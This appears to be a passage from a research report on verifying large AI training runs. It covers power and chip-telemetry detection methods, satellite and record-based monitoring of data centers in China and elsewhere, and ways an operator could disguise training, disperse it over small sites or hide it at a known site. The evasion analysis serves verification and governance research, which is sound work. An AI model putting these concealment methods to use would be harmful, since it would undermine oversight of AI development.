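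One reading a second is too slow to follow a cadence near 1 Hz, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also has eight other kinds of reading and can use slower patterns, such as how memory fills at the start of a job. The operator's own software could falsify the readings, so the method needs tamper-resistant hardware, which an outside observer cannot add without the operator's cooperation.

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a finished model, and Rahman and Tajdari also argue that this makes energy a fundamental clue. But a power meter doesn't show how many tokens the chips have processed, and running a finished model on three times as many tokens would use roughly the same energy.

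With a false-alarm rate of about 3%, the classifier might flag 3,000 chips at a site where 100,000 were all running inference. A training run on the whole site should cause it to flag nearly every chip, so the share of flagged chips is more informative than any single result. This assumes that the false alarms are spread across chips. If one non-training program resembled training, the classifier might flag every chip running it.

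### Detection when an operator disguises training

All three studies also tested operators who tried to make training look like something else.

| | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Power meter for a site | Probe on one chip's power cables | Readings from the chips themselves |
| Evidence | Simulations | Recordings of one H200 | Runs on nine GPU models |
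| Main result | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy |
| Detection of the hardest disguise | 27% of five-minute periods, 87% of runs within a day | 48 to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 43 to 87% |
| Measured cost to the operator | 93 to 267% more computing for the most effective disguises | 28 to 69% lower training speed | Not given |

In the last two columns, the figures for the hardest disguises come from classifiers that were not trained on that disguise. Both classifiers did much better on most other disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, which is more relevant to large runs than their single-GPU results.

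Longer monitoring makes disguised runs much easier to detect. The disguise that hid 73% of five-minute periods from Kimpson and colleagues' method escaped detection for a full day in only 13% of simulated runs. Most of those runs would probably have escaped the day-long test even if it had continued indefinitely.

These overheads would be a serious burden if they held at large scale. An operator who needed 93% more computing would take 174 days to finish a 90-day run on the same chips. But Kimpson and colleagues measured this overhead on a model with 30 million parameters, more than 10,000 times smaller than Reflection AI's. It is unclear whether the overhead would be similar for a leading model, and researchers have tested only the disguises they thought of.

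### When the rhythm is missing or misleading

An operator may remove the training cadence from a site's power draw without meaning to hide anything. Large, regular swings can damage nearby generators and destabilize the grid, so data centers have started to smooth them. Meier and colleagues list several commercial products for this, including racks of capacitors and the Tesla Megapack battery.

Smoothing takes little stored energy. If the 38 MW drop at the example cluster lasts 0.3 seconds of every one-second iteration, the equipment has to store and release only about 2 kWh per cycle, less than a typical home battery holds. It is harder to build equipment that can absorb nearly 27 MW during each drop and withstand tens of thousands of these cycles a day.

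If the smoothing works perfectly, a meter at the grid connection shows a flat load whether or not the chips are training. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this case, so their detection rates don't apply to it. They point out that a meter between the storage and the chips would still record the training cadence. So would a meter on the storage equipment, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the storage is inside the racks, the observer needs access to the racks.

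Loads other than training can also have a rhythm. Scientific simulations on supercomputers often alternate between computing and exchanging results. Inference can be regular too, for example when servers work through a large batch of similar requests. The hardware itself can also produce a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues measured one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in an Nvidia A100, caused by the chip's power management. That whole range lies within the frequencies they search.

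This method detects any persistent rhythm, whether or not training causes it. Gravitational-wave researchers deal with a similar problem by keeping lists of known instrumental signals and ignoring any candidate that matches one. A monitor could build such a list for each data center, but only with enough access to test the equipment. Sites legally allowed to do small amounts of training would be even harder to monitor, because the rhythm alone doesn't show how large a run is.

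In asynchronous training, groups of chips work without waiting for every other group, so their high-power phases need not coincide. If 100 equal groups ran on independent timing, their combined power swing, as a share of total power, would be about a tenth of that in a synchronized run. Kimpson and colleagues do not test asynchronous training. Failing to find a cadence is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one, unless the observer knows how the site trains its models and where it smooths its power.

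### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from inference, even with perfect instruments. In Reflection AI's run, around four-fifths of the chips were generating attempts instead of updating the model. A classifier that examined each chip separately could correctly label those chips as doing inference, even though they were part of a training run because their outputs were used to change the model's parameters.

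The difference matters for any rule that limits the computing used in training. Pre-training Reflection AI's model took about 135,000 chip-days (the number of chips times the number of days). Reinforcement learning took about 294,000, including 46,000 to 60,000 for the chips that updated the model's parameters. An inspector who counted only chips updating parameters would record less than half of the roughly 429,000 chip-days used in total.

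The site's power draw might still show a steady rhythm. If the updating chips, which use 16 to 20% of the total, all swung together by 30%, the power of all the chips combined would swing by 5 to 6%. In one set of simulations, Kimpson and colleagues' method detected every run even when the main training job made up only a fifth of the AI load. But the rest of that load was apparently smaller training jobs, whereas here it would be inference. Generating the attempts for one update can also take minutes, so the updating chips may work in bursts with long gaps between them instead of at a steady rhythm.

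None of the three studies reports a test on reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only fine-tuning, and Rahman and Tajdari list only conventional training and fine-tuning as ordinary training runs. The studies' high accuracy therefore doesn't show that a monitor could recognize a run like Reflection AI's.

Internet traffic might help a little in telling training from inference. A site with thousands of chips generating text but almost no traffic to customers could be doing reinforcement learning, but it could also be producing synthetic data or testing a finished model. Traffic to customers doesn't rule out training either, since a developer can train on their conversations, in which case the same output is both an answer and a training attempt.

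Records of data moving inside the site would be more useful than a faster power meter. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts send them to the chips that update the model, and repeatedly receive new versions of the model. At one byte per parameter, each copy of a 501-billion-parameter model is about 500 GB. An ordinary inference service does not need to replace its model every few minutes or hours, so regular transfers of new model versions would be good evidence of training. An inspector could see these transfers only with equipment on the site's internal network, or with logs the operator could not falsify.

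## Observing data centers in China and other closed jurisdictions

China has few public equivalents of the utility dockets, air permits and records requests that reveal much about American data centers, and its journalists have less freedom to investigate projects the government supports. So outsiders depend more on satellite images, which Chinese authorities can't withhold, and on what officials and companies choose to publish. Officials publish a surprising amount, but often as totals for a city or province.

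### What Chinese records contain

Internet data services in Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city with a large cluster of data centers, used 4 billion kWh of electricity in the first half of 2026, up 85% in a year, according to local statistics bureau figures in Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That is an average of about 920 MW of actual use, which outsiders rarely get to see for American data centers. But the figure covers the whole city and doesn't separate AI from other computing. The largest Ulanqab site that Epoch AI has described in detail, VNET Bayin, has an estimated 221 MW of IT power, so it could account for at most about a third of the total.

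Other records concern individual sites or companies:

- Inspection lists can name small facilities. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), a notice on energy inspections, refers to an annexed list that covers computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. Chinese statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so the threshold is about 2 MW, well below the size at which satellites become useful.
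- Investment approvals and tenders can give a planned site's location and the chips its developer wants.
- Local governments announce milestones such as completed buildings, partly to advertise their success in attracting investment.
- Landlords listed on American stock exchanges have to report to investors there. But Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, an article from SemiAnalysis, estimate that the only two such landlords, GDS and VNET, won barely a third of recent orders from ByteDance and Alibaba.

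Trading partners' customs data can also help show roughly how many servers enter the country.

Interpreting images also takes some local knowledge, because substations are often enclosed and cooling towers may stand on the roof instead of in a yard. An analyst who buys images twice a year could also miss a data center's entire construction. Caixin Global reports that a modular AI data center in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days.

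### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area, part of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn from these sources. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's investigation of the campus.

Land clearing began in October 2023 in three zones, which now contain nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, and some have no visible cooling equipment, so Cottier and Bye think they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, and Epoch AI used its cooling model to estimate their combined IT power capacity at 286 MW.

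The table shows when Epoch AI thinks each building opened or will open. The last two columns come from changes in its running totals.

| Building | Opening | Main evidence | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | Complete, with moving fans; vapor the next March | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | Complete, with moving fans and parked cars | 45 | 22,000 |
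| 5 (South) | August 2026 | Complete, with moving fans | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (estimate) | Local government's completion notice | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 (South) | February 2028 (estimate) | Under construction | 135 | 37,000 |

The first three buildings add up to Epoch AI's current estimate of 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The opening dates in the table are mostly the dates of images, so a building could have opened weeks or months earlier. In early March 2026, Building 4 had cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and Epoch AI saw no vapor. The missing vapor was stronger evidence than usual because Building 1's towers had visible vapor on the same date. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity. Ten weeks later, Epoch AI saw colored streaks from moving fans.

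No image of Building 2 has shown signs of operation. The local government announced that the building had passed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers.

### Which steps depend on Chinese statements

The cooling model alone would give a higher total than 170 MW. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area:

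286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

Subtracting Building 2's 46 MW leaves about 170 MW. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by assuming that Huawei installs them four months after sale. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Ascend 910Bs. Cottier and Bye count a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's disclosures.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Construction dates | Mostly images |
| Capacity of the cooling equipment | Images and Epoch AI's model |
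| Whether Buildings 1, 4 and 5 are running | Images |
| Whether the campus is for AI | Amount of cooling in images, and Huawei's documents about its servers |
| When Building 2 was finished | Local government announcement, consistent with images |
| Share of racks in use | Reported figure for the whole district |
| Type of chip | Estimated Huawei sales, matched to opening dates |
| Speed of each chip | Huawei's disclosures |
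| Building 6's room for 100,000 accelerators | Unverified report |

The rack figure is the weakest of these. The district also contains data centers for banks and other companies, and there is no evidence that Huawei fills the same share of its racks as they do. The estimates would rise to about 224 MW and 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack in the three buildings were in use, and fall to about 112 MW and 53,000 if half were. An overhead image couldn't show how many racks are in use.

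Estimates can change when assumptions change, even if nothing has changed at the site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists a November 6 revision that lowered estimated power from 184 MW to 170 MW and estimated computing capacity from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The revision also cut projected computing capacity from 168,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents but slightly raised projected power.

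An official figure allows a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. Inner Mongolia Daily's *呼和浩特：绿电筑云 算力向新* (2026) gives Hohhot's AI computing capacity in August 2026 as 146,000 PFLOPS (1 PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second). Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger is about 160,000 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, more than the whole city's total, but only about 80,000 in 16-bit arithmetic, which is roughly half as fast. The two figures are therefore compatible if the newspaper used 16-bit speeds. Huawei would then have about 55% of the capacity in a city with 62 computing centers, which is plausible but high, or only 28% if the city hadn't yet counted Building 5.

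Cottier and Bye's main conclusion, that Horinger is far behind the largest American site, doesn't depend on getting these details right. Their 90% confidence interval for Horinger's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and they put Colossus 2 at about 14 times Horinger's capacity. With Epoch AI's later estimate of 1,475,000 for Colossus 2, the ratio is 18, and it stays above 10 even at the top of Horinger's interval. Colossus 2 has about 7 times as much IT power, and its chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt.

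### Other large sites in China

Chip types are especially hard to guess in China, because a company may have bought several kinds legally, smuggled others and switched to domestic ones. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the site has 169 MW of power, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents. The lower count assumes that Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia designed with low arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules. If the site held the same mixture of Huawei chips as Horinger, the same power would support about 80,000 H100-equivalents. H100-equivalents also understate the H20's usefulness for inference, because its memory is fast.

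Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the site's computing capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents and says ByteDance may own and use the chips. VNET has said the campus handles requests related to training, but images of the site can't confirm this.

For two other sites, the reported use comes from unnamed sources:

- DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia and to use them for inference, with no current plans for training, according to people cited by Bloomberg (TechNode (2026)).
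- Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center with Chinese chips, switched on part of it and will use it to train its GLM models, according to a single Bloomberg source (Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*).

The report on Z.ai is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's research. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs broadly and thought only VNET Bayin and a Huawei site in Wuhu were likely to match or exceed Horinger. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, a full 1 GW site would have almost six times Horinger's capacity. Z.ai may have switched on only a small part of its site, or the search may have missed it.

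### Planned data centers in Xinjiang

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in the country's western deserts. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the plans covered 39 sites, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with about 70% of the computing capacity at one site. That share would be around 80,500 H100s and H200s, nearly the same capacity as Epoch AI estimates for Horinger.

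The reporters found the data center plans in investment approvals, tenders and company filings. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* says they also confirmed a construction site outside the town of Yiwu. These findings are good evidence of where companies were building and what they hoped to install.

The evidence about the chips is much weaker. The extracts in skybrian-links' *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* show that the documents didn't explain how anyone would obtain the chips. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had 115,000 of them or could get that many, or that smaller quantities of smuggled chips had gone to central locations. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or canceled at short notice. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports Nvidia's warning that data centers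 built with smuggled products would not be efficient or scalable.

A developer seeking land and power has a reason to name impressive chips, so the plans may have been partly aspirational. Running 80,500 chips would take more than 100 MW of IT power. Later images could show whether Yiwu has enough cooling for that load, but not whether Nvidia or Huawei made the chips.

### Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

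Smuggling makes known sales a less reliable guide to the chips in a building. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought about 452,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. The estimate is sensitive to individual cases. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips.

Chips that count as domestic can come from a foreign factory. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC. The dies had roughly the combined computing power of a million H100s. Anyone who estimated Huawei's supply only from Chinese factories would have missed them.

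When Chinese companies rent computing abroad, a data center's location doesn't show who uses it. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies can use about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Many of these are in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. An image of Johor can show the building, but only a contract, a leak or the provider's customer records would connect it to a Chinese user.

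A developer in Beijing could train a model entirely in Johor, because training needs fast links among the chips, not between the chips and the developer's office. ChinaTalk's argument that network delays make this overseas computing unsuitable for large training runs is therefore weak. Chinese restrictions on exporting user data might still limit what the developer could train on.

Tenants are hard to identify inside China too. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the country's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of what it occupies.

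### How much AI computing China has

Adding up chips gives ChinaTalk a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, gave almost the same total. The ranges are wide, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

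Official totals use different units (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure for the end of 2025. For June 2026, Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the industry ministry's figure, and Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the director of the National Institute of Data Development. The last two columns convert the totals to H100-equivalents under two assumptions about the arithmetic.

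| Official source | Date | Total (PFLOPS) | If 16-bit | If 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Data Administration | End of 2025 | 1,590,000 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| Industry ministry | June 2026 | 2,185,000 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| National Institute of Data Development | June 2026 | 2,400,000 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |

These announcements don't specify the precision. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (0dev) gives a July total in 16-bit, but 0dev is an obscure website, so this needs checking. The Hohhot comparison also suggests 16-bit. Older targets can't be compared directly with either column, because *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives China's 2025 goal as 300 EFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about 15 times more slowly than 16-bit.

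If the official figures are for 16-bit computing, much of the apparent disagreement disappears. ChinaTalk's total, excluding computing abroad, is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, only 13% above the official total for the end of 2025. The growth since then is harder to explain, because an increase of 0.8 million H100-equivalents in six months would nearly equal ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese chips sold to date. Domestic production and imports may have risen sharply, or officials may have started counting capacity that already existed. The two official totals for June also differ by about 10%, perhaps because the agencies define AI computing differently.

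Counts of sites or racks cover all data centers, not only those used for AI. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, while the official count of 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025 would imply about 34 GW. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. If AI chips filled 24 GW at Horinger's ratio of chips to power, China would have more than 11 million H100-equivalents, four times ChinaTalk's estimate, so most of that capacity must be empty or used for something else.

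The number of sites is even less informative. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 data centers in the province, with about 65,500 PFLOPS of AI computing. Hohhot has 62 computing centers but more than twice the AI computing, which is ten times as much per center.

### The Gulf states and Russia

Outsiders have few public dockets to consult in the Gulf, but developers make many announcements to attract customers and investors. American companies are often partners or suppliers, so their disclosures and US export licenses add evidence. For example, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. Clear desert skies also make it easy to check progress with satellite images, such as those of Ajman used to check Khazna's claims.

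Russia is harder to observe, partly because there may be little to see. Yandex's Chervonenkis, the highest-ranked Russian machine on the November 2021 list of the world's top supercomputers, has 1,592 Nvidia A100s, or about 500 H100-equivalents. It would need only 1 or 2 MW, too little to stand out in images. Russia also stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022, so analysts depend on its trading partners' records and on leaks. There appears to be no public estimate for a Russian AI site as detailed as the one for Horinger, but this is weak evidence about what Russia has.

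### What governments disclose

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to collect and share intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects, but it didn't describe the agencies' methods or any findings. American intelligence agencies don't appear to have published an estimate for any particular foreign AI data center.

None of the people familiar with US investigations of chip smuggling who spoke to Bloomberg for its Xinjiang report had previously heard of the construction there. They also didn't know of a smuggling network capable of delivering 100,000 chips to one place. Public Chinese documents can therefore contain information that is new to some American officials, though intelligence agencies may have known more than these people did.

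Public government estimates can also differ widely from private ones. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the year's total at 805,000. Part of the gap may come from the TSMC dies, which Huawei could turn into finished chips without making new silicon.

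China's government probably has much better data than outsiders do. Its industry ministry announced in 2026 that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Cloud providers have the best records of the computing that Chinese companies use abroad. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It wants the US government to require providers to identify their customers, which would reveal users that satellite images cannot show.

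## Whether a large run could be hidden by dispersal or disguise

Most of the data centers that outsiders have found belong to companies that needed permits, customers or investors and made little effort to hide the buildings. An operator determined to hide a large training run could build a secret site, spread the run over many small sites, or carry it out in a data center that is already publicly known. Satellites and public records are much more useful for finding a secret site than for detecting a run hidden in either of the other two ways.

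### The argument from scale

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that nobody can hide a large run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the usual reason, which is that the largest data centers use too much power and take up too much space. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A large run needs many chips.
2. The chips need a lot of power.
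3. The power turns into heat.
4. Removing the heat takes equipment that is visible from outside.
5. Someone looks at the place where the equipment stands.
6. The observer recognizes it as part of a data center.

The number of chips an operator needs depends on how capable a model it wants. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. An operator could also use fewer chips for longer, but Rahman estimates that runs longer than about four and a half months are not worthwhile at current rates of progress, because a run that started later with better chips and software would overtake them. At that length, the earlier example of 5 × 10^26 operations would still take about 66,000 H100s. If an international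 agreement slowed progress enough to make two-year runs worthwhile, about 12,000 would be enough.

The power needed for a given amount of computing is also falling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so after three years the work of a 174 MW cluster would take about 42 MW, which is still far more than an ordinary building uses.

The premise about heat is the most certain of the six, because it follows from the conservation of energy. The step from heat to visible equipment is less certain, because equipment that removes 100 MW of heat has to be large but may stand among similar machines at a factory, or release the heat into water instead of air.

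Whether anyone searches for hidden data centers depends mostly on money and motive. Epoch AI, for example, doesn't search whole countries for them. A government enforcing an agreement would have a stronger reason to search, and could use old images to see how a suspicious building was constructed.

The weakest premise is that outsiders would recognize a disguised data center. The program that detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample was used to look for ordinary data centers, and nobody has published a comparable test on disguised ones.

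The argument is therefore strong for a single undisguised site of 100 MW or more. It is much weaker for small or disguised sites, and it doesn't apply to secret training at a site outsiders already know about.

### A single secret site

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten apply their 10 MW detection threshold only to unconcealed sites. They think nobody can rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

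Even at the lower end of that range, 10,000 H100-equivalents running at one-third utilization could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, more than twice the 2.1 × 10^25 that Rahman gives for GPT-4.

This range is an untested judgment, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that researchers have barely studied active concealment. The only upper limit they give, about a million untraced chips, is ten times the top of the range.

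An underground site would hide the computer halls from satellites, but it would still need a power supply and a way to release its heat. Excavation also takes time and produces a lot of rock that trucks have to carry away. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers underground sites and data centers disguised as ordinary industrial buildings more likely than underwater ones, but says both might be easier to detect once they are running. The paper studies only the underwater option in detail.

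Heavy power use and cooling would look normal at a shared industrial site. An observer with good records could still compare the plant's electricity use with its output. Wasil and colleagues mention a precedent in which economists checked China's reported growth against its energy use. Making a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 14 MWh, so a smelter that diverted 100 MW to computers for a year would produce about 63,000 tonnes less metal than its electricity use implied. That gap would be easy to notice, but a government hiding the site might also control the records.

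An underwater data center could be hard to detect in operation but much easier to detect during construction. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would draw 150 to 200 MW. In most coastal waters, they would warm the surface by less than the natural variation in temperature, and neither optical nor radar satellites could detect the equipment. Underwater microphones could detect the hum of its electrical transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 km, and ships and pumping stations hum at similar frequencies.

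Building the site would be harder to conceal. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and analysts can track those ships by transponder and radar satellite.

Repairs would also be difficult at an underwater site. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Some of these faults need repair in person, so an underwater site would need either many spare parts installed in advance or frequent visits by ship. The only company operating such sites commercially, China's Highlander, had reached 2.3 MW by May 2026 at its Shanghai facility, which is only partly submerged. A secret underwater cluster of 100,000 chips is therefore very unlikely in the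 near future.

### What secret nuclear sites suggest

The history of nuclear programs partly supports both sides. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Open Nuclear Network, a nongovernmental group, used commercial satellite images to find new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Satellites can therefore reveal underground work, at least when analysts already know where to look.

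North Korea's uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon shows that observers can see a building without knowing what is inside. In November 2010, officials there showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said contained 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had photographed Yongbyon for decades, and international inspectors had been there until April 2009, but no public analysis had identified the hall.

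A centrifuge hall of that size needs little power and cooling, so it is a better analogy for a small AI cluster in an ordinary building than for 100,000 chips drawing 174 MW.

### Twenty sites instead of one

An operator could try to hide a 100 MW data center by splitting it into twenty 5 MW sites. Scher and Thiergart use a similar example, with 100,000 H100s divided into twenty groups of 5,000. They estimate that each group would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a government that had the chips could probably hide each one. Their figure seems to cover only the servers. With networking and cooling included, the earlier calculation gives 8.7 MW per site, still below 10 MW.

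If observers have the same chance, p, of finding each site, and the sites are independent, then:

chance that they find none = (1 − p)^20

Even a poor search would probably find at least one site of a training run spread across 20. If the search has a 5% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of them is 36%. If the chance per site is 10%, this falls to 12%.

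Independence is doubtful, though. The sites would probably share a design, so a search that missed one would be more likely to miss the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the observers' method can't recognize this design at all, and a 50% chance that it finds each site with a probability of 10%. The average chance of finding a site is still 5%, but the chance of finding none rises to:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 12% = 56%

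| Average chance of finding each site | None found if independent | None found if the method may not work at all | None found if observers find all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 56% | 95% |
| 10% | 12% | 51% | 90% |

The third column assumes a 50% chance that the method is useless. Under that assumption, improving the method barely helps (56% versus 51%). A second method that works in a different way would help much more.

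Observers who have found one site can also look for others with the same design, supplier or owner. A single set of purchase records could expose all twenty sites. If there were an independent 20% chance of that, the chance of finding none would fall from 56% to 45%.

Finding one site would also reveal only a twentieth of the computing capacity. A 5 MW data center is not unusual, so the observer would still need evidence that this site and the others were part of one training run.

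### What dispersal costs the operator

In the simplest form of training across several sites, each site has a copy of the model and exchanges a correction for every parameter at every step. For a model with 671 billion parameters and 32 bits per correction, each site must send about 2.7 TB and receive as much at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take eight days over a typical home connection, and the whole run about 5,000 years. Even at 5 Gbit per second, each exchange would take 2.4 hours, while a step inside a single data center takes seconds.

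Low-communication training avoids most of this delay by letting each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges results. Epoch AI reports that a method called DiLoCo allowed up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. At 5 Gbit per second, exchanging results every 500 steps would reduce the average delay from 2.4 hours to about 17 seconds per step. Sending the results at lower precision, and while training continues, reduces the delay further.

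A newer version of DiLoCo also lets groups of chips continue without waiting for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found that it needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training across groups. With eight groups, it matched the quality of ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. This is good evidence that the method works over long distances, but the model was about one-fortieth the size of Reflection AI's.

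Dispersal can also make training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is like dividing the training computation by 1.5, and simple extrapolation suggests a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. The same curve gives about 1.8 for twenty sites. An operator who replaced a single 100 MW site with twenty 5 MW sites could accept a run that takes 1.8 times as long, which would give observers more time, or could add sites. Each added site lowers efficiency slightly, so matching the speed of the 100 MW site would take about 41 of the 5 MW sites.

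The extra sites would make the run easier to detect. If each site independently had a 5% chance of being found, the chance of observers finding none would fall from 36% to 12%. With a 10% chance per site, it would fall from 12% to about 1%. But the operator may need fewer than 41 sites, since Douillard and colleagues' results suggest that newer methods lose less quality. Scher and Thiergart mention an extra cost of 30%, but only as an illustration of what a government could easily afford.

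Researchers haven't shown that low-communication training works at the scale of the leading models. Covenant-72B, the largest published run using DiLoCo-type methods that Rahman identified in May 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the estimated total for Grok 4. Rahman's simulations suggest that much larger dispersed runs are feasible, but they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model.

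Epoch AI is also optimistic about the technology but doubts that decentralized projects will match the leading developers this decade, because they are unlikely to gather enough chips. This is a good reason to expect volunteers and small companies to stay behind, but it applies much less to a government that already owns the chips.

Dispersing a run doesn't reduce the number of chips the operator needs, and any loss of efficiency increases it. Evidence about purchases and untraced chips is therefore at least as useful for detecting a run spread across twenty small sites as for detecting one at a single large site. Rahman includes chip tracking among the most effective countermeasures for this reason.

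### What the links between sites reveal

Some large companies already train across several sites without hiding it. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its first Gemini models in multiple data centers, using its own fast network. SemiAnalysis reports that Google's largest AI data centers are close together in two regions, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska, which keeps the links between sites short. *Multicluster training*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, reports that Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie has said the company can combine AI data centers around the world over a dedicated network.

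Such networks could become much larger. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run across sites thousands of kilometers apart, although Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Rahman puts the fiber length in that example at 4,800 km.

A fiber contract or digging permit for a network like this can show which sites it connects, its route, its completion date and sometimes the customer. That would be good evidence that the sites could work together, but weak evidence that they were training a model, because companies also need fast links for backups and customer traffic. The contract may not show the network's capacity, since the owner can often increase it by replacing the equipment at each end of the fiber.

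Low-communication training may leave no such record. Google DeepMind used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which it describes as relatively achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. A single 400 Gbit/s link can carry about 80 times the upper figure, so the lack of a new fiber contract is almost no evidence against dispersed training. Network companies could measure the traffic, but Rahman doubts this would help much, because most internet traffic is encrypted and the volumes would be unremarkable.

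### Undeclared training at a known site

The operator of a known data center doesn't need a new building, power line or cooling system to start a secret run. The 100,000 chips in the example would make up less than 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. If those chips had previously been serving customers, the site's total power use and heat output might hardly change.

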